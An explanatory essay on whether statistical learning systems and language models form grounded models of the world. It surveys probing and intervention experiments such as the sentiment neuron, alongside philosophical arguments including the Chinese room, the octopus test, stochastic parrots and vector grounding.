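# Whether statistical learning systems form grounded models of the world, of people and of themselves

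## What it means for a learned system to have a grounded model

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that engineers have fitted to data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Image classifiers, chatbots and video generators are learned systems, and nearly all of them are now neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic, with each stage using the output of the one before. Engineers measure how far a network's outputs are from the data and adjust its numbers to narrow the gap. They do not write in descriptions of malignant moles, chessboards or disappointed customers. Researchers and philosophers disagree over whether the fitting produces a model, inside the network, of the things the data came from, or only a large stock of correlations.

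### Statistical fitting

A network that classifies handwritten digits receives each picture as 784 brightness values, one for each pixel in a 28 by 28 grid. It outputs ten numbers, one confidence for each digit from 0 to 9. To compute them, it multiplies and combines the brightness values using its parameters. These start at random values, so the first outputs are no better than guesses. Each training picture comes with the right answer, and a formula turns the mismatch between output and answer into a single number, the prediction error. Calculus gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of pictures, many thousands of times.

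Language models are trained by the same procedure, except that the text itself supplies the correct output, which is whatever comes next. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an early one that is small enough to describe in full. It was trained on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and after each byte it produced a probability for every possible next byte. (Current language models predict words or pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) It had about as many parameters as there were reviews. After a million updates, which took a month on four graphics processors, its error was 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to giving the byte that actually came next a probability of about 46 per cent, on a geometric average. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes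 would give an error of 8 bits per byte.

A network's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, change with every input. The review network updated the values of 4,096 units after each byte, and these values served as its summary of the text so far. The prediction error did not measure whether the customer was pleased.

### Correspondence, aboutness and use

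One of those 4,096 values nevertheless rises when customers are pleased and falls when they are angry. A person who concludes that the network has a grounded model of the customers could mean any of three things, which people often confuse.

The most modest claim is correspondence, which means that the value rises and falls with something in the world, here the customer's mood. A researcher can check this by comparing the two.

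Saying that the value is *about* the customer's mood, that it means or refers to it, is a stronger claim than saying that the two correspond. A tree's rings correspond to its age, but nobody supposes that the tree thinks about its age. What aboutness requires beyond correspondence is as much a question of philosophy as of measurement. For words and other symbols, philosophers call it the symbol grounding problem.

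Another question is whether the network uses the state it contains. A network may contain the right state but compute its outputs some other way, or it may rely on a state that fails as soon as the inputs change. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. It did well on photographs like those it was trained on, but its developers noticed that it tended to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in their dataset. A feature like the ruler, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut.

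Good performance does not even establish that a system's internal states correspond to the world. A programmer could write a perfect predictor of tic-tac-toe boards by storing every sequence of moves in a table with the resulting board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses this case to argue that a definition of world models has to be based on a network's internals rather than its performance.

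### A definition of a world model

Their own definition makes correspondence testable, and an extension of it covers part of the question of use. The definition does not address aboutness. They start from the example of a robot vacuum cleaner.

Let W be the world, here a living room with a robot in it. An observation function α, here a camera, turns the state of the room into an input X, a list of pixel values. The network is a function f from X to an output Y, the commands to the robot's motors. Cutting the network at some layer splits it into two functions: f₁ maps X to the activations Z at that layer, and f₂ maps Z to Y. In symbols, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where ∘ means "applied after". The candidate model M is the robot's position on a floor plan.

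Two routes lead from the room to the floor plan. On the direct one, φ₁, somebody looks at the room and marks the robot's place. The other runs through the machine: the camera takes a picture, f₁ turns the picture into activations, and a function g reads a position off the activations. Z contains the world model M if both routes end at the same mark:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Real networks meet this condition only approximately. Li and colleagues set no threshold for how closely a network must meet it, and they accept that one that meets it roughly may be mixing a model with brittle rules of thumb.

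As it stands, the condition is empty because any g satisfies it. If M is whatever g outputs and φ₁ is the entire route through the machine to M, every network has a world model of something. An elaborate g might also find the robot itself, and the experimenter would then learn about g and nothing about the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case in which a complex enough mapping can match even a network with random parameters to any causal model the researcher hopes to find. Both functions must therefore come from classes of simple functions that the experimenter fixes in advance. For g, these might be linear functions (weighted sums of the activations) or the value of a single neuron. For φ₁, there is often no mathematical description of W, and "simple" then means that a person can describe the function in ordinary terms and carry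 it out. Li and colleagues admit that this is vague.

A world model counts as *learned* only if no function of the same simple kind can compute M directly from the raw input X. For example, if a ceiling camera films a dark robot on a pale floor, a weighted sum of pixel values already gives the robot's position. Finding that position in Z as well would show only that f₁ had preserved it.

This condition excludes more than one might expect. Tables of how often words occur near each other already encode gender distinctions and the pairing of countries with their capitals in roughly linear form. Researchers have found linear maps of places and dates inside language models, but Li and colleagues decline to call these maps learned without further work, for the same reason. A similar problem arises with physical systems. Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are usually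 enough to reconstruct the full state of a system with n dimensions, so a network that receives such readings may contain information about the full state simply because its inputs do.

Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the output Y either. When engineers train a network to report sentiment, it is unsurprising to find that the network represents sentiment.

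### The sentiment neuron

The review network is their worked example. Radford and colleagues had fitted a simple classifier to the network's 4,096 final values to test whether they helped sort reviews into positive and negative, and one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 values.

| Symbol | Role | In the review network |
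|---|---|---|
| W | World | Reviewers and their feelings |
| α | Observation | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | Input | The text of a review |
| Z | Activations | The values of the units |
| Y | Output | The next character |
| M | Model | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | From W to M | A person's judgement that a review is positive or negative |
| g | From Z to M | The value of one unit |

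Whether this world model is learned, in the sense of the definition, depends on which functions of the raw input the experimenter allowed beforehand. Since g takes one unit as input, the comparable function of the text takes one byte, and no single byte reveals a reviewer's sentiment, so the neuron easily meets that standard. The case is weaker if the experimenter also allows counts of short word sequences as a simple reading of the text. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, Radford and colleagues report 95.64% accuracy for a linear classifier on the 500,000 most frequent sequences, and 95.22% for their own linear classifier on the network's full state. Much of the sentiment can therefore be read from short word sequences without the network.

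### Probes and interventions

The classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted is a probe, the experimental form of g. To make a probe, a researcher runs a trained network on many inputs with known labels, records the activations, fits a small function that predicts the labels from the activations, and tests it on inputs not used in the fitting.

A probe's high score shows that the information can be extracted, but it may also reflect the probe's own ability to learn. To account for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give words arbitrary labels, which the probe can only memorise, and subtract its accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real property. The difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for more complex ones. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, recounts that probes can also recover a property that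 was of no use for the task the network was trained on, so finding a property is only weak evidence that the network uses it. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that the probe cannot read.

Probes are also poor at showing where a network keeps its information. Radford and colleagues thought that nearly everything their network retained about sentiment was in the one neuron. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed that neuron from the classifier's input and refitted the classifier. Accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film reviews, went from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also drew 100 neurons at random 1,000 times, and most of these sets predicted sentiment better than the neuron alone. So the neuron is one of many good sources of information about sentiment in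 the network. The experiment does not show whether the network relies on the neuron when predicting text, because it changed only the classifier's input.

Testing whether a network uses what a neuron represents requires intervention, which means changing activations while the network runs and watching the output. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews, and the reviews came out mostly favourable or unfavourable, respectively. Li and colleagues build intervention into their definition. They call a world model causal if its state predicts some aspect of the output, which here is the tone of the text. The neuron meets this definition, but it leaves most of the output undetermined, since a review's tone does not determine its next character.

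Interventions come in two main kinds. One removes information. If w is the direction that a linear probe has found, the researcher replaces the activations h by

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which is h without its component along w. If performance then drops, the component was contributing. If it does not drop, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. The erasure may also have been imperfect, or have damaged something else. The other kind swaps information: run the network on a favourable review, copy the component along w into its run on an unfavourable one, and see whether the output changes sides. A successful swap shows that the component is enough to move the output.

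Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tried both removal and swapping on more modern language models. They found sentiment along a direction that runs across many neurons, and deleting it removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on the Stanford reviews. The swaps worked less evenly. In one model, swapping along a direction from an ordinary linear probe reversed the model's output in 86.4% of template sentences but only 16.8% of real review phrases. A direction fitted for the swap itself did so in 100% and 53.5%, and a random direction in less than 1%. The direction used to read a state from the activations is therefore not always the best one for controlling it, and even the better direction accounts for only part of what the model does with real text.

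Neither tool shows how well a state will work on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have to test this by changing the inputs. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each short review, the accuracy of the classifier on the network's final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word did little harm, but adding ten did as much harm as one word had done on the short reviews. This suggests that the final state follows the tone of the latest words, which agrees with the writer's verdict in most reviews, and that the M in the table may be slightly wrong. Li and colleagues speculate that in general-purpose systems researchers will find at most *local* world models, which hold for some states of the world and not for others.

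### Models that simulate

Many authors expect a world model to do more than hold a readable state. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards, formalizes this idea as a model that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. A program can then try out actions in the model before taking one. Li and colleagues' definition requires none of this, as they acknowledge. Their floor plan shows where the robot is, but it need not show where the robot will be after a left turn.

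Mitchell describes a scale of models, due to the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that starts with the look-up table. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where Mercury will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. On this scale, the sentiment neuron is a map with a single coordinate. Mitchell reserves "world model" for the top of the scale, where models include causes and counterfactuals, and when she wrote she knew of little evidence that language models had anything so detailed. A researcher who reports a world model based on a linear probe is using the term more loosely, so the two can both be right about the same network.

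### Three views

Three views dominate the dispute. The first is that a system cannot learn meaning from the statistics of text, however well it fits them, because the form of text alone does not connect words to things. The second is that text is a projection of the world, and that a network which learns to predict text well enough comes to model the world and the people who wrote it. The third is that learned systems mostly acquire shortcuts and memorised patterns, which score well on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar data.

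In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language-processing researchers whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". They ran the survey in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, and 67% agreed for models that also had images or other sensory data. The sample was 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Americans were heavily over-represented, which matters because 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so nobody can tell how many of the 51% had in mind correspondence, aboutness or the ability to cope with new cases.

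## The view that statistics of form cannot supply meaning

Nearly half of the researchers who took a side in that survey said that training on text alone could never be enough. The best-known argument for this view is older than language models. Philosophers first used it against programs that followed hand-written rules, and its defenders later extended it to programs that fit statistics.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

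In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He follows rules that tell him which characters to hand back, based on the shapes of the characters he receives. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer running these rules as a program would do, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that the computer would not understand it either.

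The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), treated the room as one case of a wider difficulty. He argued against the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, tokens of arbitrary shape, by explicit rules that depend only on the shapes. People can interpret the output of such a system, just as they can interpret the words in a book, but Harnad called the resulting meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in their heads. The symbol grounding problem is how a system could have meanings of its own.

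Harnad's example is a learner whose only source of information is a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of unfamiliar characters using others, which the learner must look up in turn. An adult who already speaks another language might just manage it, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, by drawing on knowledge of the world and of languages. Harnad thought that somebody learning Chinese as a *first* language this way would never get off the "merry-go-round", and he believed that a purely symbolic program was in the same position.

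He left open the possibility that machines could mean something, and proposed building meaning up from the senses. Internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina would let a system tell one horse from another. Learned detectors for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys would let it attach the name "horse". Once it had attached enough names, it could learn others from definitions. For example, a system that can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

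Harnad proposed that neural networks could learn these detectors, and he denied that networks were symbol systems. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism covered neural networks, whereas Harnad's problem concerned only symbolic AI. So if the dictionary argument applies to language models, it applies because of their training data rather than how they compute. Engineers train them on text, where the word "horse" appears with other words but never with a horse. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates the problem in this form, for systems whose internal representations are statistically linked to one another but not linked to things in the world.

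Critics of Searle usually reply that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and room might understand Chinese. After all, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Vincent Müller recounts in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) that Searle rejected this reply, even for a room with cameras and microphones attached. Müller grants that the man understands nothing, and takes the story to show that we need to explain how a system can understand when its central symbol manipulator does not. The story supports no more than that, because one part's lack of understanding does not settle what the whole can do.

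The dictionary argument is harder to dismiss. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) suggests that symbols may be grounded in other symbols, and enough relations between words do narrow down what the words could mean. But even *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), which calls Searle's reasoning arbitrary, concedes that patterns of word use can show that two words have similar meanings without showing what those meanings are. A more promising reply is that training text is very unlike a dictionary. It contains complaints, recipes, news reports and repair manuals, which people wrote partly because of what had happened to them.

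### The octopus test

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), applies the argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

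O can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, O has no idea what a coconut is, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say O would fail at this point. When they put A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the output was "You're not going to get away with this!", which did not explain how to make a weapon.

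The story supports two arguments. The first concerns what a language model can learn:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely the intents that people use the expressions to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent.
2. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so it receives only form, the observable marks or sounds of language.
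3. Form alone does not carry enough signal to determine which intents go with which expressions.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

The second concerns what it can do:

5. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, so no stock of remembered exchanges will cover them all.
6. A system without meaning can only fall back on how people answered similar-looking messages.
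7. Therefore its use of language will eventually diverge from that of somebody who understands.

Bender and Koller support premise 3 with two smaller thought experiments. In the first, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without inputs, outputs or a compiler, is asked to run a program. In the second, a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are "ridiculous" and say this is their point, because the training data lack what the tests require.

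They also cite studies of children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief contact with a live speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. This evidence is awkward for their case because television supplies pictures along with the words. If the findings apply to machines at all, they suggest that adding pictures to text would not be enough. They may have little bearing on machines, since a language model trains on far more words than any child hears.

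Most critics deny premise 3. What people write depends partly on how things are, so the patterns in their writing contain information about the world. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, but insist that it is incomplete. But how much of the world can be recovered from text is an empirical question, which an argument from principle seems unable to settle.

Other critics reject the definition in premise 1. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states. On their view, a system with the right relations has meaning, whatever inputs it has received. Bender and Koller chose their definition to capture the conveying of intents, which they regard as a core function of language. Neither side can refute the other by experiment.

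The second argument does make a prediction, and the evidence so far is against it. A commenter on the forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that Bender and Koller said completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM". Language models now complete it routinely, and chatbots give sensible answers about bears and sticks. The weak point is premise 6, which assumes that a system without grounded meaning can rely only on resemblance to old messages. If an octopus could work out from enough text how sticks, ropes and bears behave, it could answer messages unlike any it had intercepted.

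The failed prediction does not refute conclusion 4. Bender and Koller said that if programs that learn translation from unpaired texts in two languages became as accurate as programs trained on paired translations, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. One can say the same of any other success, so no success can refute the claim about meaning, but the claim also does not predict what the systems will be able to do.

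### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender and her co-authors, gave the view its slogan. It described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data, guided by information about how often they combine and without reference to meaning. The reader supplies the meaning, as A does when she accepts the octopus's compliments. The paper warned that high benchmark scores mislead the public and researchers when nobody asks how the systems achieved them. It relied on the octopus paper for the claim that the models do not understand, and added no separate proof.

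*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the charge is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others. It accurately describes training, since developers reward a model for reproducing the next piece of text. But the training goal does not determine what the network computes to meet it. The claim that models only recombine stored sequences is about those computations, and it fits the sentiment neuron poorly, because that neuron holds a running summary of tone that appears nowhere in the text as a sequence of characters. A probe cannot test the separate claim that nobody intends anything by a chatbot's sentences.

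Whether the lack of intent matters depends on how "meaning" is defined. The literary scholar Ted Underwood, writing in the journal Startwords, says it doesn't trouble him, because historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. A defender of the parrot charge can answer that the historian supplies that meaning, just as Harnad says readers supply the meaning of a book.

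### What assertions can teach

Some critics of the Java example pointed out that real code contains tests. A programmer who writes `x = 3; assert x == 3` asserts that two expressions have the same value, and is usually right. A learner that saw enough such lines might work out what assignment does. Bender and Koller replied that the learner would first have to know how to interpret a test. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, set that objection aside and asked whether assertions would be enough even for a perfect learner.

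They let ⟦e | κ⟧ stand for the value of an expression e in a context κ, the context being the text on either side of it. The learner may put any number of questions to an oracle, ℵ, which reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

Each answer is an assertion. The learner must turn every expression into an internal representation after finitely many questions. A second program, which cannot query the oracle, then receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide whether the expressions are equal in that context. If it always decides correctly, the learner has *emulated* the language's meaning.

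A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. In a language of whole numbers and plus signs, `2+6` is worth 8 wherever it appears. Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can emulate every such language. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first match. The search always ends, because the expression equals itself. If shorter strings come first, `2+6`, `4+4` and `8` all receive the position of `8`, so the learner can tell that they are equal by comparing positions. The learner can sort expressions by value this way, but it cannot learn from the positions what eight is, so it has achieved only correspondence and the problem of aboutness remains.

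Variables and pronouns break transparency. The variable `x`, for example, can be 3 in one program and 5 in another. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small Python programs to show that emulation can become impossible without transparency. Each program defines a function, `leq()`, that returns whether a number n is less than M, and then prints either `leq()` or `True`. The learner can see n, which varies from program to program, but not M, which is fixed for the whole language and may be infinite.

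Suppose that M is infinite. Whenever the learner asks whether `leq()` equals `True`, the answer is yes. The learner has to stop somewhere, say after trying values of n up to 1,000,000. If M were 1,000,001 instead, the learner would have received the same answers and built the same representations. Yet at n = 1,000,001 the function is true in the first language and false in the second, so the same representations cannot be right for both. However long the learner continues, there is some finite M that it cannot distinguish from an infinite one.

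The proof is sound, but it establishes less about text than the paper's title suggests. It requires n to be unbounded. If n has a ceiling, as Merrill and colleagues note, the learner can find the cut-off quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The proof also counts a single mistake as total failure, a standard no human speaker meets. More seriously, the obstacle is not specific to text. Someone who could run the programs and watch the screen, but could not look up M, would get the same information the oracle gives and fail in the same way.

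Merrill and colleagues say that their proofs do not cover natural languages, which they expect to be harder. In their model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas "that dog" may refer to whichever dog the speaker is pointing at. Unlike writers, their oracle never lies or makes mistakes, but ordinary text may carry information that the oracle's yes-or-no answers leave out. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the idea on trained models and found that they emulated meaning substantially less well when a language was not transparent. This is evidence that meaning is harder to learn from such languages, but it does not show that learning it is impossible.

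### Borrowed grounding

After chatbots arrived, Harnad returned to the subject in *Language Writ Large* (2024), written as a dialogue with GPT-4. He holds that ChatGPT does not understand, and that nobody understands how it does what it does. It lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, the ability to pick out and act on the things its words refer to. Humans ground some words directly and learn others from descriptions, which he argues work only because they draw on the directly grounded words. He offers what he calls hunches about why ChatGPT performs so well without this grounding. One is that propositions, in sufficient quantity, come to resemble what they describe. If that is right, text captures much of the world's structure, as critics of premise 3 assert.

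Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue formally that language models depend on human experience. They diagram two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the human route, the person consults human writing and interprets it. On the machine route, the person prompts a model and interprets the string it produces. The diagram has a separate arrow for people's direct experience of the world, but the machine route has no such arrow. The writers of the training text had seen and felt snow, and could be asked to justify what they said about it. A model trained on their sentences learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. They argue that the model therefore circumvents the symbol grounding problem rather than solving it, because it uses words that others have grounded.

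An obvious objection is that people also rely on other people's words. Most of what anybody knows about Paris comes from reading or hearsay, and nobody has ever seen an electron. Floridi and colleagues accept that reading is one way a person comes to be connected with Paris, so they have to explain why it does not connect a model too. Their answer is that a person brings other experience to what they read and belongs to a community that holds speakers accountable for their claims. That is a reason to think that a model's connection is weaker than a person's, but not that the model has none, particularly on accounts of reference that require only a causal chain of use leading back to the thing named.

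Floridi and colleagues also consider the possibility that some of a model's internal states track features of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who named the vector grounding problem, think such states might refer to those features. Floridi and colleagues reply that any tracking would still be parasitic, because it would come from text that grounded people wrote. The dispute is then about where a state came from rather than what it does. Two networks with identical parameters would behave identically on every test, but on this view one might have grounded states and the other not, depending on how each was trained. That difference does not matter for predicting whether a system will cope with an unfamiliar situation.

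### Pictures, tools and feedback

Few current chatbots satisfy premise 2, because developers also train them on captioned images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on whether the code they write passes its tests. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only on string prediction, and they allow that meaning can be learned from additional data to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Captions link words to pictures, a link that the pile of unlabelled photographs lacked. Test results give the model information about what programs do, which removes the obstacle in the Java example. Ratings carry some information about whether an answer served the asker's purpose, though raters may also reward an answer for sounding confident.

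The view's other defenders disagree about how much this changes. Searle thought sensors would make no difference. Harnad thinks they could, if they belong to a robot that can do everything a person can do with the things its words name. He points out that Searle could carry out a chat program by hand but could not turn himself into a robot by following instructions, so Searle's thought experiment does not apply to such a robot. He adds that understanding feels like something, and that nobody knows how to explain why, even for a robot like this.

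Floridi and colleagues take a position in between. They say a system that acted in the world, or perceived it through images, could achieve a partial grounding of its own. They cite experiments by Carta and others, who trained language models by trial and error in interactive environments and improved the fit between words and actions in limited domains. Floridi and colleagues' reservation is that such a system only processes digital representations of sensor data. But when a person sees a horse, the brain also receives only encoded signals, in the form of nerve impulses from the eye, so encoding alone cannot disqualify the machine. If the human body contributes something that a camera and a motor do not, Floridi and colleagues need to say what it is and how much of it a system must have.

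## The view that learning to predict builds models of what produced the data

People mostly write "the bridge is closed" when a bridge is closed. Some critics of Bender and Koller conclude from this that a system that has to predict the next sentence may do best by keeping track of whether the bridge is open.

### Prediction and compression

The reason for expecting this comes from information theory. A system that gives the next symbol a probability p can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits, so whatever predicts data well can also compress it well. The review network's error of 1.12 bits per byte means that it could shrink Amazon reviews to about 14% of their original size. But nobody could unpack the file without the predictor, so the size of the predictor counts too. The full cost of storing data D with a predictor M is

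L(M) + L(D | M)

where the first term is the length of a description of the predictor, and the second is the length of the data once the predictor is available.

Suppose the data are a list of correct sums of two numbers below 1,000. The answers can be predicted with a table that has an entry for each pair, up to a million entries, or with the procedure children learn at school, adding column by column and carrying, which takes a few lines to describe. The table is shorter for a list of three sums, but the procedure is much shorter for a long list, because it stays the same size as the list grows. It also works for pairs that were never on the list. According to the compression argument, the same holds for text and images, so past some amount of data, the most compact way to predict them is to represent whatever generates them.

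This argument assumes that the data contain enough information about their source. If two different worlds would have led people to write the same text, distinguishing between them does not improve prediction. The argument also assumes that the source is simpler than its output. The rule for addition is simpler than a list of sums, but the source of the web includes several billion people, and no network could hold a full description of them. We can expect at most a partial model of whatever affects the wording most. That includes the writers' mistakes, so a good predictor of text about vaccines has to continue false claims as well as true ones.

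The assumption about training seems to me the hardest to justify in theory, because the formula penalises the size of the predictor, while training mainly penalises prediction error. Engineers fix the number of parameters in advance, and a large network can memorise a great deal. Training might still favour short descriptions because of its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern a learner tends to adopt when several fit the data, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

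If the argument succeeds, it yields an internal state that corresponds to the source and that the network uses. Aboutness needs a further argument.

### Five notions of grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière begin by separating five relations that researchers all call "grounding".

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
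| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the feel of a kick |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they are saying | Asking someone to rephrase an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | A diagnostic program that looks up symptoms |

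They argue that only referential grounding bears directly on whether a system's states are about anything. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves unexplained how the second representation connects to the world. Harnad's own remedy has the same problem, because an internal copy of a horse's shape is another representation, and we still need to explain what makes it a copy *of a horse*.

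Coelho Mollo and Millière support the point with a thought experiment in which implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "football" to sights, sounds and movements as richly as a person does, but like a language model, it would have learned from records of other people's interactions with the world. If learning from such records means that a language model's words can't refer to things, the same is true of this network's words. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but this is a difference of degree.

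### Causal history and human feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions for reference from theories that philosophers developed for animals. First, a state must carry information about a thing through a causal connection with it. Smoke carries information about fire in this way, but it doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it. The second condition is therefore a history of selection, in which evolution, learning or training kept the state *because* it carried that information. For example, evolution kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it has failed to do what it was selected for, so it makes sense to call the result an error.

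Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because things affect people, people write about them, and the text affects the models' parameters. For the second, *The Vector Grounding Problem* relies mainly on the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, in which developers reward answers for being helpful, harmless and accurate. Accuracy depends on the facts, so when this training preserves an internal state because it leads to true answers, the state acquires the function of tracking the facts. The paper is more tentative about prediction alone, suggesting that it may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where a state that tracks the position helps to predict the next move.

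Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that such a history depends on human raters for its connection to the world. The theory's credibility came from its application to organisms that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. An animal that misjudges a predator dies regardless of anyone's opinion, whereas a chatbot that misjudges a fact loses reward only if a rater notices. This is a good objection to ratings, but it is weaker when the reward comes from running a program or moving an object. Coelho Mollo and Millière now point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training data combine images and language with bodily states and actions. Some internal states in these models persist because they help to choose actions that succeed.

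A different difficulty, raised by a commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, is that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that it behaves successfully, yet few people want to say that those states mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière may have to accept that the controller's states do mean something, in a minimal way. This is less odd than it sounds, because they claim only that states can have content, and deny that content brings understanding or a mind.

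I find the sentiment neuron more troublesome for the account. Training may have kept it because it carries information about the writer's mood or about the tone of the latest words. These usually agree, so the history of selection does not obviously decide which one the neuron is about. Philosophers have long had the same problem with frogs, because evolution may have tuned their eyes to flies or merely to small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept.

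Reference can also be explained without appealing to internal states. On the causal-historical account of names, associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to people who knew him. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes how Mandelkern and Linzen apply this account to language models, whose inputs are strings with histories of use. Koch argues that models can inherit the reference of names and some other terms in the same way. This would answer the objection that a model's words refer to nothing. However, a photocopied encyclopedia also contains names that refer, so inherited reference is not evidence that a system has a model of Napoleon or of anything else.

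### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning comes from relations inside the system is easiest to accept for a word like "and". Someone who knows what follows from "A and B" arguably knows everything about what "and" means. The meanings of comparative words such as "larger" and "slower" also depend heavily on the inferences they allow.

The relations among words sometimes copy relations in the world. Orange is closer to red than green is, and the ways people use the three words may reflect this. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes experiments in which Patel and Pavlick showed language models the numerical screen codes for some colour words and asked for the codes of others. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did well. They also drew small grids out of text characters and showed the models which positions a few spatial words described. GPT-3 could then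 use related words that it had not been shown in the grids, even in rotated grids, but smaller models could not.

The standard objection is that many networks of concepts are equally coherent. If you exchange "left" and "right" throughout, every relation within the system stays the same. Something outside the network has to determine which version fits our world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that at least some of its representations need a more direct connection to it. The grid experiments suggest that a few such connections might orient many other representations, because a handful of examples was enough to orient the rest. But those examples were also text, and they connected the words only to a grid of characters.

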